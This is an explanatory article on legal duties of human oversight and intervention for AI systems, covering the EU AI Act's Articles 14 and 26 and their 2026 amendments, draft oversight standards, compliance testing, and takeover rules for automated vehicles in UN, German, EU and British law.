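# Human oversight and intervention duties for vehicles, medical devices and general-purpose AI

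## What a human-oversight duty is

A human-oversight duty is a legal duty to make sure that people can monitor an AI system, understand it and act on it while it is in use. The best-known example is in the European Union's AI Act, a law in force since August 2024, which attaches the duty to "high-risk" systems such as AI for hiring, policing and many medical uses. The high-risk rules do not apply yet. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) gives December 2027 and August 2028 as the new starting dates after a postponement. The idea also appears outside Europe. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) cites a review of 41 policy documents from around the world, in which two demands recurred: limits on decisions that a machine takes alone, and room for human discretion.

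An intervention right is narrower than an oversight duty. It is a given person's legal and technical power to overrule a system, take over from it or stop it. An oversight duty can exist formally even when the person cannot intervene in practice. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three groups that received different levels of support. Advisers had formal authority to override it, but the European Data Protection Supervisor's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) reports that they had too much work and too little guidance, and that some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides.

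### Three cases and four powers

An automated driving system (ADS) is hardware and software that together do the whole driving task within set conditions. One such system has been driving a car on a motorway for half an hour when the lane markings end at some roadworks. A chime sounds, and the driver has to take the wheel.

A radiologist opens a mammogram. Next to it, software displays a rating of how suspicious the image looks. She examines the image, disagrees with the rating and enters a different category.

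An AI agent carries out multi-step tasks by acting through other software, and usually runs on a general-purpose model, such as a large language model. Suppose an office worker has told an agent to organise a client meeting. The agent has booked a room and sent half of the forty invitations when she notices that the date is wrong.

All three people step in, but their powers differ. There are four such powers, and calling them all "oversight" tends to hide the differences.

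Approval means that an action doesn't happen until a person agrees to it. The radiologist has this power in effect, since nobody acts on the software's rating until she signs her report. Laws rarely require approval, but Article 14 of the AI Act does for systems that identify people at a distance, for instance by their faces. Two competent people must confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though police and border control may be exempt.

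Monitoring takes place while the system is running. Monitoring alone does not change what the system does, and Sterz and colleagues do not consider someone who only observes to be an effective overseer. The driver has handed most of the monitoring to the car, which has to detect a situation it cannot handle and alert him. The EDPS lists the belief that systems will reliably do this as a common mistake about oversight. A system may register high uncertainty and still continue if its designers gave it no mechanism for handing over control.

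Overruling or reversing applies to a result, and how much it achieves depends on when it happens. The radiologist's disagreement does the patient no harm because nobody has acted on the software's rating. The office worker can cancel the room, but people have already read the invitations. The EDPS makes the same point about software that picks out suspects for arrest, where a human check may free someone wrongly arrested, but only after the arrest.

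Stopping means halting the system itself, which the EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) distinguishes from overruling. Under the checklist, operators should have the possibility of an override written into their job description. Separately, they should have "stop-the-line" authority to pause the whole system when they suspect a systematic fault, without fear of reprisal. The radiologist may reject every rating she sees and still have no say over whether the hospital keeps using the software. The driver can stop the car, but that can be the worst choice available, because a stationary car in the fast lane is a hazard. He needs a safe state, a condition in which the stopped system does no further harm, such as a car parked off the lane.

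An older vocabulary sorts oversight by the person's role. It appears in the ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI that a group of experts drew up in 2019 and the European Commission publishes. With a human in the loop, the process cannot finish without a person's active decision. With a human on the loop, the system runs by itself while a person monitors it. A human in command decides whether and how to use the system, and may look only at its results as a whole. *Human oversight of AI systems*, in the legal newsletter In Principle, illustrates human in command with software that decides on pay rises. The person in command would check whether the rises taken together respect a set level of parity, without examining individual decisions.

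These labels are imprecise. "On the loop" doesn't specify whether the person can stop anything. The driver, usually called a fallback user, fits none of the three well, since he may not have to watch the road while the ADS drives but must be ready to take over when it prompts him. The office worker could be in any of the three positions, depending on how often she has set the agent to ask for permission.

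### Four conditions for effective oversight

Whether any of the powers does any good depends on the person who holds it. Sterz and colleagues, a team of psychologists, lawyers, philosophers and computer scientists, start from what oversight is for. They take its main aim to be reducing risk and ask what a person needs in order to do that. Their answer has four parts, and an overseer who lacks one of them is not effective:

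- Causal power. The person can make a real difference to the system or its effects. A factory robot may need a stop button, while for software that ranks university applicants it can be enough that someone may disregard the ranking. A broken button gives only a "pseudo-option", and so does a workplace that ignores whatever the overseer does.
- Epistemic access. The person knows enough about the situation: what the system is doing, what could go wrong, which interventions exist and what each would lead to. Perfect knowledge is unnecessary.
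- Self-control. The person can decide on any of the available actions and carry it through. Drink or lack of sleep can destroy this, and so can boredom. Their example is a job watching a fleet of autonomous vehicles that is so uneventful that a normal person's mind wanders.
- Fitting intentions. The person wants to reduce the risk, with proper regard for the others whom it affects. A racist who oversees university admissions has power, knowledge and self-control, and uses them to do damage.

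Sterz and colleagues argue that the first three conditions together make someone morally responsible for an outcome, so effective oversight equals moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. By this reasoning, someone whose employer puts them in front of a screen without the information needed to act is not an effective overseer, and is not morally responsible for failing to prevent an accident. Sterz and colleagues warn against inferring legal responsibility from this, because its definition varies from one area of law to another.

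The conditions can also be met to different degrees. "Effective" means effective enough for the setting, but Sterz and colleagues leave open how much is enough, which is a large gap for a regulator. The four conditions are useful for finding what an arrangement lacks but a poor basis for certifying that it is complete. They are also a conceptual proposal, and Sterz and colleagues say that linking them to practical factors such as training or time pressure will take considerable empirical work.

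The EDPS adopted the four conditions in 2025 but replaced self-control with the operator's "agency", the ability to override a decision when appropriate. This shifts the emphasis from attention to authority. For vehicles, the original wording is the better test, because a driver already has the authority to override but may not be paying attention. Sterz and colleagues also compared their conditions with the oversight article of the AI Act. They found counterparts for the first three but hardly any for fitting intentions, because the legal text covers what people do and not why they do it.

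The weak points differ across the three cases. The driver has plenty of causal power if he has time to use it, but Sterz and colleagues note that time pressure removes it when he has only a split second to override. He mostly lacks knowledge. After half an hour of not driving, and perhaps half asleep, he has to work out where the nearest lorry is and why the car is handing back control. His intentions are the smallest concern, because he could be hurt in a crash too.

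The radiologist seems much better placed. She has the image and the training, and nothing happens without her. But she saw the software's rating before she reached her own judgement, and it may have influenced what she saw in the image. This is a form of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Sterz and colleagues mention the remedy of withholding the machine's answer until the person has reached their own. She may also have an incentive to let a doubtful rating stand if the hospital wants a written justification for every departure from the software.

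The office worker is in the weakest position to oversee her system. Her stop button can prevent the agent's next step but can't undo the last twenty. She caught the wrong date because she happened to look, and with a busier agent she might have had no chance. Gardhouse and colleagues note that agents can operate at superhuman speed, sometimes together with other agents, and that people understand little about how they reach decisions. She also wants the meeting organised, while a mistake would partly affect the people who get the invitations. This is a mild version of a conflict that Sterz and colleagues describe in hiring, where one manager has to guard against unfair rankings and also pick the strongest candidates. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) acknowledges that designers may be unable to keep people with conflicting interests from overseeing badly, though more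 satisfying work could make good intentions more likely.

### Provider, deployer and intended purpose

The AI Act divides the duty of human oversight between providers and deployers. The European Commission's *Article 3*, the Act's list of definitions, defines a provider as whoever develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name, for money or for free. A deployer is whoever uses a system under its own authority, except in a personal, non-professional activity. The firm that sells the mammogram software is a provider, while the hospital and the office worker's employer are deployers. Very roughly, the provider has to build the system so that people can oversee it, and the deployer has to assign oversight to people with the competence and authority to do it. If the office worker has the same agent plan her sister's wedding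 at home, there is no deployer, so nobody has a deployer's duties.

With agents the chain is often longer. One company trains the general-purpose model, a second builds the agent on it, and a third deploys the agent. Gardhouse and colleagues say that, as a result, the model's developer knows the model best, while those further down the chain know best what it is being used for. The Act's oversight article binds only high-risk systems, and *In Principle* stresses that the article does not cover models.

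The most important term is intended purpose, which means the use for which the provider intends a system, including the specific context and conditions, as described in the provider's instructions, sales material and technical documents. Whether a system is high-risk and what its oversight must cover both depend heavily on this purpose. Oversight has to address risks from the intended use and from "reasonably foreseeable misuse", meaning departures from that use that could be expected of ordinary human behaviour. An amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also relies on the concept. According to its preamble, AI has a safety function in a product only if the provider has made preventing or reducing danger one of its purposes.

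### Fixed and open purposes

Lawmakers can write a precise intervention duty when they know four things in advance: the task, the place, the overseer and the safe state. For the car, the task is driving, the place is a type of road under set conditions, the overseer is the person behind the wheel, and the safe state is a stop out of traffic. For the mammogram software, the safe state is simpler because the radiologist can read the image without it.

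When the office worker's agent went on sale, nobody knew any of these four things. It might have been booking rooms, editing accounts or deleting files, for a lawyer or for a teenager. Gardhouse and colleagues show how this uncertainty limits two familiar tools. A kill-switch that shuts a system down when certain events occur works only if someone can name those events beforehand. A rollback, which returns a system to an earlier condition, needs a defined safe state, and an agent that takes irreversible actions may leave no such state to return to. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act tacitly relies on the assumption that one can draw a boundary around a system when it goes into use, which holds for many conventional systems but easily fails for agents.

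The contrast between fixed and open purposes is not absolute. Cars have a fixed purpose but still end up in conditions that their designers did not plan for, and the EDPS gives missing or damaged road markings as an example. A provider can also narrow an open purpose by declaring what its product is for, but draft guidelines that the Commission published in May 2026 limit this. As Gardhouse and colleagues summarise them, a general-purpose system counts as high-risk unless its provider excludes high-risk uses consistently in all the relevant material, and a disclaimer in the terms of service alone is not enough.

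Software can fall on the same side of the line as machines that move in the physical world. The mammogram tool is only software, and so was the symptom checker that Babylon Health supplied for a service of Britain's National Health Service. Each had one medical job in a known setting, so a regulator could say who ought to check its output and when. This did not guarantee good oversight, because the symptom checker advised patients directly and they were badly placed to spot a wrong answer. Being inside a physical product does not determine which side a system falls on either. The preamble to the 2026 regulation states that AI does not acquire a safety function merely by being part of a regulated product, and it excludes functions that serve only convenience or user assistance.

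### What the evidence can show

Legal texts set out who must do what, but they cannot show whether anyone does it or whether it helps. The most direct evidence on those questions comes from controlled experiments, in which researchers give people a machine with planted errors, count how many errors they catch, and change one condition at a time. These experiments are limited because an afternoon in a laboratory does not closely reproduce the conditions of someone who has already worked hundreds of night shifts.

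Operating records, such as logs of takeovers and overrides, come from real service, but the counts are hard to interpret. The EDPS treats a system that needs frequent intervention as one that was not ready for use. A count near zero may mean that the machine works very well or that the overseer has stopped looking. One way to tell which, included in the EDPS's checklist, is to insert false anomalies into the work at regular intervals and record how accurately and quickly the operators respond.

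Accident investigators can reconstruct a single failure almost second by second, including what the overseer could see and reach, but they seldom learn how often the same arrangement had worked before. Theoretical arguments can show without data that a duty is impossible to meet, as when a law requires a system to stop in a safe state and no such state exists. They cannot establish how common that situation is in practice.

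## The EU AI Act's oversight rule and the products it reaches

Article 14 of the AI Act requires human oversight, and lawmakers have not changed its text since they adopted the Act in 2024. The European Commission's online edition of the Act as it stood on 27 July 2026 labels the passages amended that month, and Article 14 has no such labels. The amendments did change when the article starts to apply and which products it covers.

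### Article 14, paragraph by paragraph

Under paragraph 1, providers must design high-risk systems with suitable interface tools, so that people can "effectively" oversee them during use.

Under paragraph 2, human oversight aims to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, particularly those that persist after the provider has met the Act's other requirements, on matters such as data quality, accuracy and cybersecurity. Oversight is therefore partly a backstop, which makes the overseer's job difficult because many of the errors left to catch are ones the provider's engineers could not remove.

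Paragraph 3 requires oversight measures that match the system's risks, its level of autonomy and the context of use. A provider can build measures into the system where technically feasible, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. For example, if the maker of the mammogram software worries that the program's rating sways the radiologist, it could make the program hide the rating until she has entered her own, or write in the instructions that she should read the image first. Paragraph 3 seems to allow either, but the written instruction works only if the hospital enforces it. VDE's *Human oversight for high-risk AI systems* (2026), a summary by the German association for electrical engineering, adds that providers must build in constraints that the system cannot override.

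Paragraph 4 contains most of the substance. The provider must supply the system in such a way that the overseers can do five things:

- Understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations and monitor its operation, so that they can detect and deal with anomalies, malfunctions and unexpected performance.
- Remain aware of automation bias, above all when the system gives information or recommendations for a person's decision.
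- Interpret the output correctly, with whatever interpretation tools are available.
- Decide in any particular situation not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output.
- Intervene in its operation or interrupt it, through a "stop" button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt "in a safe state".

The requirement on automation bias is the least demanding of these. An overseer must be able to stay aware that she may rely too heavily on the system, but the paragraph does not require her to rely on it less.

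The power to reverse an output comes too late once something like the office worker's invitations has been sent. The paragraph's opening words require the five abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate", which leaves providers some room, though how much is unclear. A provider might argue that reversal is not "appropriate" for a system whose actions are final, although those are the actions a person most needs some control over.

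Article 14 does not define a safe state, so each provider has to work out what it means for its own product. Switching off is enough for mammogram software, but a ventilator that stops leaves the patient without air. It needs a different safe state, such as a basic fixed breathing rhythm with an alarm to call staff.

Paragraph 5 also requires two people to separately verify any match made by remote biometric identification, the recognition of people at a distance. Policing, migration, border control and asylum uses are exempt only where EU or national law considers this check disproportionate. Even where the exemption applies, Article 26 forbids police searching recorded footage from relying solely on the system's output for decisions that have adverse legal effects on a person.

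### What deployers owe, and the gap

*Article 26*, from the same European Commission online edition, sets out the duties of deployers. They must take technical and organisational measures to use a high-risk system according to its instructions, and monitor it on the basis of those instructions. They must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them. If deployers have reason to think that the system may present a risk even when people use it as instructed, they must inform the provider or distributor and the supervising authority without undue delay, and suspend its use.

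The Act requires an ability to stop the system, and its suspension rule adds a duty to stop. This duty falls on the organisation, not the person at the screen, and depends on what the organisation has noticed. A hospital that never compares the software's ratings with later diagnoses will seldom have a reason to suspend it. Deployers must also keep any automatic logs they control for at least six months. If the logs record overrides, an auditor could at least count them.

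Gardhouse and colleagues find a gap between the two articles. The provider must either build oversight measures into the system or specify them for the deployer, but on their reading the deployer has no duty to implement the specified measures. The deployer's general duty to follow the instructions does not clearly extend to setting up complex oversight mechanisms. Its monitoring duty covers only passive observation and suspending use of the system when a risk appears. The one explicit oversight duty left is to appoint competent people. Gardhouse and colleagues find such limited duties hard to justify, since deployers are closest to what the system does in the world.

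Article 26 does not expressly require deployers to carry out the oversight measures that the provider has indicated, but it assumes they will, since it leaves them free to arrange their own staff and resources for doing so. VDE's summary lists implementation among the deployer's tasks. A hospital that ignored a clear instruction to have the radiologist read each image first would struggle to show that it had followed the instructions for use. The gap matters more when the instruction is vague, for example when it asks only for "suitable supervision", or when following it would mean hiring staff. Regulators cannot settle the point through enforcement until the duties start to apply, but the amended Act calls for Commission guidelines on Article 26.

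Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on deployers*, a law firm's guide, explains that certain deployers must also assess a system's impact on fundamental rights before they first use it, and that the assessment must describe how they implement human oversight in accordance with the instructions for use. This requirement covers public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and deployers that use AI for credit ratings or to price life and health insurance. The description gives an authority something to compare with practice, though it doesn't prove that anyone carries out the measures. The duty applies only to uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, so a hospital doesn't need to make this assessment for AI that is high-risk only because it is a medical device.

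The 2026 amendments also loosened a related duty on AI literacy. Providers and deployers previously had to ensure that their staff had enough AI literacy. They now have to take measures to help staff develop it, but need not guarantee any specific level in any individual. The duty to choose competent overseers for high-risk systems remains.

### Which products owe Article 14

Article 14 covers only high-risk AI. A system can fall into that category through its use or through product law. Annex III lists eight areas, including education and the administration of justice, in which AI for particular tasks counts as high-risk. Under product law, AI is high-risk if it is, or is a safety component of, a product that is covered by one of the EU product safety laws listed in Annex I and must undergo a conformity assessment by an outside body.

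Annex I has two sections, and the oversight duty differs greatly between them. In the copy hosted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, Section A includes the regulations on medical devices and in vitro diagnostics (tests on samples such as blood), and Section B includes those on aviation security and two- and three-wheel vehicles. In activeMind.legal's copy, Section B also includes the two regulations on type approval, the procedure by which authorities clear a model of car for sale.

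For Section A products, the high-risk requirements apply directly. Whoever assesses the device under medical device law must check compliance with Article 14 as part of the same procedure. The maker of the mammogram software will therefore have to give the radiologist all five abilities, as far as is appropriate and proportionate.

Section B products are mostly outside the Act. Article 2(2), as amended by the European Union's 2026 regulation, lists the few provisions that apply to them: the classification rule, a new article on real-world testing, and a closing group of articles that mainly amend other laws. Article 14 is not on the list. A car maker whose automated driving system is a safety component therefore has a high-risk system under the Act but no duties under Article 14. This is odd, since Article 14's clause about a stop button and a safe state seems to fit a moving machine better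 than almost anything else in the Act's scope.

The requirements reach these products only through their own sector's law. Under the 2026 regulation, for example, when the Commission adopts certain detailed rules on AI safety components in aircraft, the AI Act's high-risk requirements "shall be taken into account". This is weaker than a duty to copy them, because the Commission can consider a requirement and decide that it does not suit aircraft. The preamble goes further, stating that the sector laws will incorporate corresponding requirements "in due course", but it gives no date and is not binding. For now, a driver's right to take the wheel from an automated system depends on vehicle law.

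Under the new testing article, member states may let makers of Section B products test their AI in real conditions to check it against requirements that include Article 14. A car maker could therefore join a trial that checks its system against an oversight standard it has no direct duty to meet.

### What the 2026 amendments changed

The amending regulation, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026. Its most visible change is to delay the high-risk rules, which were due to apply from August 2026, or August 2027 for products. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for AI in Annex I products. The preamble attributes the delay to late technical standards and the slow creation of national authorities.

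The transitional rule may matter as much as the dates. A high-risk system already on the market on its compliance date falls under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Under the preamble, once a provider has lawfully sold one unit of a type and model, it can keep selling units with no new obligations while the design stays the same. A hospital could therefore buy mammogram software in 2030 that never had to meet Article 14, if the first copy reached the market before August 2028. How often this happens will depend on what regulators treat as a significant change in software that its makers update every few months. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

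The regulation also moved machinery, such as industrial robots, from Section A to Section B. Article 14 will therefore no longer apply directly to a factory robot with an AI safety component. But lawmakers gave the Commission less discretion here than for aircraft. It must add health and safety requirements to the machinery regulation that "reflect" the AI Act's high-risk requirements and give a consistent level of protection. These must apply by 2 August 2028. If the Commission does this, the robot's operator should end up with something close to what Article 14 provides.

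The third change narrows the term "safety component" by tying a safety function to the provider's stated purpose. But a component whose failure would endanger health and safety still counts, whatever purpose the provider states. For example, a program that adjusts the timing of a lift to save electricity is a safety component if a fault could make the lift move with its doors open, but not if a fault would only make people wait. The change does not affect the mammogram software, which is covered as a medical device in its own right.

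The last change lets the Commission limit how specified articles apply to particular high-risk systems where a Section A law already gives equal or better protection, as long as overall protection does not fall. It must adopt the necessary acts by 2 August 2027. The specified articles are 9 to 15 and 17 to 25, which include Article 14 but not Article 26. The Commission could therefore relieve a medical device maker of the design duty in Article 14 while the hospital kept its duty under Article 26 to appoint competent overseers. This would depend on whether device law contains an equivalent of Article 14, and a pending reform of that law may affect the answer.

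| AI system | Does Article 14 apply directly? | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring | Yes | 2 December 2027 |
| Products in Annex I, Section A, such as medical devices | Yes, unless the Commission limits it because device law protects equally well | 2 August 2028 |
| Machinery, now in Section B | No, but the Commission must write matching requirements into machinery law | 2 August 2028 |
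| Cars and aircraft, in Section B | No, only through the sector's own rules | None fixed |

### The unfinished standard

The Act uses broad words such as "effectively" and "appropriate", and the EU relies on technical standards to specify what they require. European standards bodies write these standards at the Commission's request. Once a standard is cited in the EU's Official Journal, it becomes a "harmonised" standard, and a provider who follows it is presumed to meet the requirements it covers.

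The original plan was to cover logging, transparency and human oversight in a single document, prEN 18229-1. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) still described it that way in April. The drafters have since divided the work. *AI trustworthiness framework*, the entry for prEN 18229-1 from the European standards committee CEN, now lists only logging as its subject and shows that the draft went out for public comment on 28 May 2026. Human oversight has its own draft, prEN 18229-3, which the German standards institute published on 7 August 2026 for comment until 7 October.

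Nannini and colleagues report that the target for the whole set of standards is the fourth quarter of 2026, and that six of the most delayed drafts may be published straight after a positive vote. A comment period that ran into October left less than three months to meet that target. CEN's entry lists the logging draft as not harmonised, and the Serbian standards institute (ISS) shows no citation in the Official Journal in its record for the oversight draft, *prSRPS EN 18229-3* (2026). Until the standards arrive, providers can use national advice such as the practical recommendations in *Human oversight guideline* (2025) from AESIA, the Spanish AI supervisor.

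The table of contents of DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the German edition of the oversight draft, shows that the draft goes well beyond the Act. One clause covers the "reaction timeframe", which Article 14 does not mention, although a stop button only helps if there is time to press it. Another covers cases in which real-time human intervention is technically infeasible, so the drafters evidently expect such cases among high-risk systems. The draft sorts oversight into review after the event, intervention when an alert sounds, and continuous monitoring. It treats disregarding, overriding, reversing and moving to a safe state as separate functions, each with its own requirements. For biometric identification, it has clauses on using technical means to block unreviewed results and on keeping reviewers independent of each other.

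Like the Act, the draft standard has a clause on awareness of automation bias, but it also has one on testing for it. If the testing clause stays in the final version and the tests involve real users, providers who rely on the standard will have to find out whether their design makes people over-trust the system, which Article 14 alone doesn't clearly require.

The draft is unlikely to close the gap that Gardhouse and colleagues describe. It has clauses on measures that deployers carry out, including limits on the residual risk, but BSI's *AI trustworthiness framework*, the British institute's notice of the draft, says that it is primarily for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service. It is not written mainly for a hospital deciding how many radiologists to assign, or for how long at a stretch.

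### Checking compliance

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes a range of ways an authority could check whether a provider has met Article 14, from checklists to experiments. A checklist turns the article into items an auditor can tick, such as whether the overseer has been trained, has been told about over-trust and has a stop button. Checklists are inexpensive, but a company could pass one while its overseers catch nothing. The list could also grow indefinitely, with items on the overseer's skills, the length of her shifts and much else.

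In an experiment, overseers would work with the system for a set period while researchers record whether they notice faulty outputs, intervene when they should and correctly override bad decisions. This measures what the Act is meant to achieve, but it requires people trained in such studies, and the results may not transfer from one workplace to another. Langer and colleagues point out that nobody knows how often to repeat the test, for instance after a software update or a change of staff. They suggest using checklists and adding experiments where a checklist gives no clear result. That is sensible, though it would miss cases where the oversight passes every item on the checklist and still fails.

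Attempts to turn the Act into practical checks have so far tended to rely on checklists. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen et al., 2025) matches the Act's requirements with verification methods and classifies each method as a control, which checks processes and safeguards, or a test of how the system behaves. Five of its seven methods for robustness and safety are tests, including stress testing and simulated attacks, but all seven for human oversight are controls. For example, an assessor would confirm that an operator can take control at any time, but would not measure whether operators do so when needed. Three of the seven oversight methods concern users' consent, preferences and ability to opt out, which Article 14 does not require.

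Langer and colleagues warn that without testable standards almost any arrangement could pass, because a company can always explain afterwards why its version of oversight was the best available. Small firms, on the other hand, may hold back from using AI because they cannot tell whether they comply.

A lawyer can tell from the Act alone that the maker of the mammogram software will have to give the radiologist a way to reject its ratings, that the hospital will have to give her training and support, and that a car maker has neither duty to the driver under this law. It would take an experiment to find out whether the radiologist will notice a wrong rating near the end of a long list, and the result might not hold at another hospital.

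## Rules on who can intervene in an automated vehicle

Because cars fall outside Article 14, vehicle law determines who can take over from an automated driving system (ADS). Half a century ago, lawmakers assumed that whoever sat in the driving seat was driving. The law now also covers cars with nobody in that seat. The person who can step in may be someone in a control room or, in an emergency, a firefighter at the roadside.

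### The Vienna Convention

The 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic sets common road rules for its member countries, including most of Europe. Article 8 requires every moving vehicle to have a driver who can control it at all times. The convention defines a driver as any person who drives a vehicle or guides animals on a road. *Automated Driving Roles*, an online glossary of legal terms in this field, notes that the treaty does not settle whether a company or an automated driving system (ADS) could be that person, although its provisions on permits, conduct and physical control strongly presuppose a human.

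An amendment in force since 2016 accepted systems that influence how a vehicle drives if they meet UN vehicle regulations or the driver can override them or switch them off, but it still required a driver to be present. Article 34 bis, in force since July 2022, treats the requirement for a driver as satisfied while the vehicle uses an ADS that complies with the applicable technical rules and with national law on its operation, though it does not make the ADS the driver. The article has effect only within the territory of the country whose rules apply, so it does not give a driverless van operating legally in Germany the right to continue into Poland.

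Article 34 bis leaves it to UN technical regulations and national laws to specify who can stop the vehicle or take over from it. These rules differ depending on whether anyone is sitting at the wheel.

### Ten seconds to take over

UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane-keeping systems, which drive a car on motorways and similar roads while the person at the wheel does something else. When the UN's vehicle regulators adopted it in 2020, it limited these systems to 60 km/h. Amendments in force since January 2023 raised the limit to 130 km/h. The systems may operate only on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic.

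The system must check continuously that someone is there to take over. If the driver leaves the seat for more than a second or unfastens the belt, it must ask for a handover. It must also look for signs that the driver is available, such as blinking, deliberate head movements or use of the controls. If it has detected fewer than two such signs in the last 30 seconds, it must give a distinctive warning, and if the driver does not react within 15 seconds, it must ask for a handover. These checks test whether the driver is awake and within reach, but do not require the driver to watch the road.

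The car keeps driving during this request, which is called a transition demand. When the system knows about an event in advance, such as the driver's exit, the demand must come early enough for the car to stop before that point if nobody responds. For an unexpected event, such as roadworks missing from the map, it must come as soon as the system detects the problem. The demand starts with a visual signal and either a sound or a vibration, and any film on the car's screen must stop. Within four seconds, the warning must become stronger and include something the driver can feel.

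If the driver still does not respond, the system carries out a minimal risk manoeuvre, switching on the hazard lights and slowing the car to a standstill while aiming to brake no harder than 4 metres per second squared. After a severe failure, it may start the manoeuvre immediately. Otherwise, it must wait at least ten seconds after the transition demand.

A car at 130 km/h travels about 361 metres in ten seconds. Braking from that speed at 4 metres per second squared takes another 163 metres and nine seconds.

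| Time after the transition demand | What happens if the driver does nothing | Distance covered at 130 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | Visual signal with a sound or vibration | 0 m |
| 4 seconds at the latest | Stronger warning that the driver can feel | 144 m |
| 10 seconds at the earliest | Minimal risk manoeuvre begins | 361 m |
| About 19 seconds | Car stands still | 524 m |

The figures in the table are for a car that holds its speed for the whole ten seconds, although the regulation lets it slow down earlier. At the original limit of 60 km/h, the same sequence covers about 201 metres. Raising the limit therefore made the stretch of road the system must handle alone more than two and a half times as long.

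The interval can be much longer if the driver has fallen asleep. If the system uses its full allowances of 30 seconds since the last sign of driver activity, 15 seconds of warning and 10 seconds of transition demand, a car at 130 km/h travels almost two kilometres before it begins to brake. This is acceptable only because the ADS is still driving competently throughout.

The system must give the driver at least ten seconds to take over. This does not mean that people need ten seconds, and measured takeover times vary a good deal. A transition demand also does not help with a hazard 100 metres ahead, which the car reaches in under three seconds. Regulation 157 requires the system to act on its own to avoid a collision in such emergencies.

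Drivers can normally take over at any time by using the controls, without waiting for a takeover demand. But even in this model, which is built around a driver, regulators let the system delay the handover during an emergency manoeuvre until the danger of collision has passed.

### The control room

A car with no one at the wheel can't make a transition demand to anyone on board. A 2021 German law therefore created the technical supervisor, a natural person who can remotely switch off the vehicle's driving system and approve manoeuvres. The vehicle may operate only in an approved area, where it must be able to do all the driving.

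If a driverless shuttle is stuck behind a broken-down lorry and cannot pass without illegally crossing a solid white line, it must put itself into a minimal risk condition, the term in vehicle law for a safe state, and contact the supervisor. According to *Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles* (2026), the supervisor evaluates the situation and either approves a manoeuvre the vehicle has proposed or suggests another. The shuttle then carries out the manoeuvre itself. German law requires it to check the supervisor's suggestion and refuse if carrying it out would endanger people. The supervisor must also evaluate the vehicle's reports on its own condition and take measures to secure a vehicle that has stopped.

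*Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles* classifies the technical supervisor as a remote assistant who responds to requests, because the automated driving system does all the driving. German law treats remote driving as a separate activity, and a trial ordinance allows it on public roads from 1 December 2025 to 30 November 2030. According to *Automated Driving Roles*, someone who steers remotely is legally the driver and must meet requirements on licences, fitness, workplace and communications. Someone who remotely approves an overtaking manoeuvre could therefore have a different legal position from someone who steers the vehicle through it.

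Regulation 2022/1426, which the European Commission (2022) adopted for approving the automated driving systems (ADS) of fully automated vehicles, also allows an on-board operator and a remote intervention operator to intervene without driving. The on-board operator may activate or deactivate the ADS, request a minimal risk manoeuvre, confirm a manoeuvre that the ADS proposes while the vehicle is stationary, order a slow movement after a stop, and change the route. The remote operator may do the same from outside the vehicle when it is safe.

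The EU regulation is also unusually specific about restarting a stopped vehicle. *Automated vehicles* (2026), a paper on this problem, reports that the vehicle may leave its minimal risk condition only after the system's own checks, an operator, or both have confirmed that the cause is gone. If the manufacturer's safety concept relies on a remote operator, the vehicle must have cameras or similar systems showing its interior and surroundings. This equipment requirement applies what Sterz and colleagues call "epistemic access". An operator who can't see a child behind the vehicle shouldn't clear it to move, though a camera doesn't guarantee that the operator will notice the child.

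Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 defines the user-in-charge as a person in the vehicle who could control it but is not doing so. While an authorised driving feature is on, this person is immune from prosecution for the way the vehicle drives, including for speeding or going through a red light. The immunity doesn't cover duties unrelated to driving, such as insurance, and it ends when the time allowed by a transition demand runs out, whether or not the person has taken control.

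Responsibility for the driving passes to an authorised self-driving entity, the company named in the vehicle's authorisation. According to *Automated Driving Roles*, this company faces duties to provide information, civil sanctions, and changes to or loss of its authorisation instead of prosecution for driving offences. If the vehicle causes a crash while driving itself, the insurer is directly liable to the injured person, so that person doesn't first have to prove which company was at fault.

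For journeys with no user-in-charge, the Act requires a licensed operator with general responsibility for detecting problems and responding to them. The operator must be competent, financially sound and ready to oversee the journeys. It need not be the same company as the authorised self-driving entity, so one firm may be responsible for how a taxi drives and another for detecting that it has stopped on a level crossing. The government has not yet brought the full authorisation and licensing system into force. A separate pilot scheme changes some of the ordinary taxi and bus rules so that the government can issue permits for automated passenger services.

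The British arrangement fits Sterz and colleagues' argument that people are responsible only for what they can affect. The difficult case is a user-in-charge who wakes two seconds before the transition period ends and then becomes legally responsible for a car at motorway speed. The Act deals with this by requiring that the vehicle can cope safely if the user fails to take control, so the user does not have to take over immediately to meet that responsibility.

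### Two global rules and their legal force

On 24 June 2026 the UN's vehicle forum, WP.29, adopted two sets of rules for automated driving with largely the same technical content. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that they fall under separate agreements. UN Regulation 185 falls under a 1958 agreement whose members include the EU, Japan and South Korea. It binds the countries that apply it, and they recognise each other's approvals. Global technical regulation 26 falls under a 1998 agreement that also includes the United States, China and Canada. It has no direct effect, and each country decides whether and how to adopt it.

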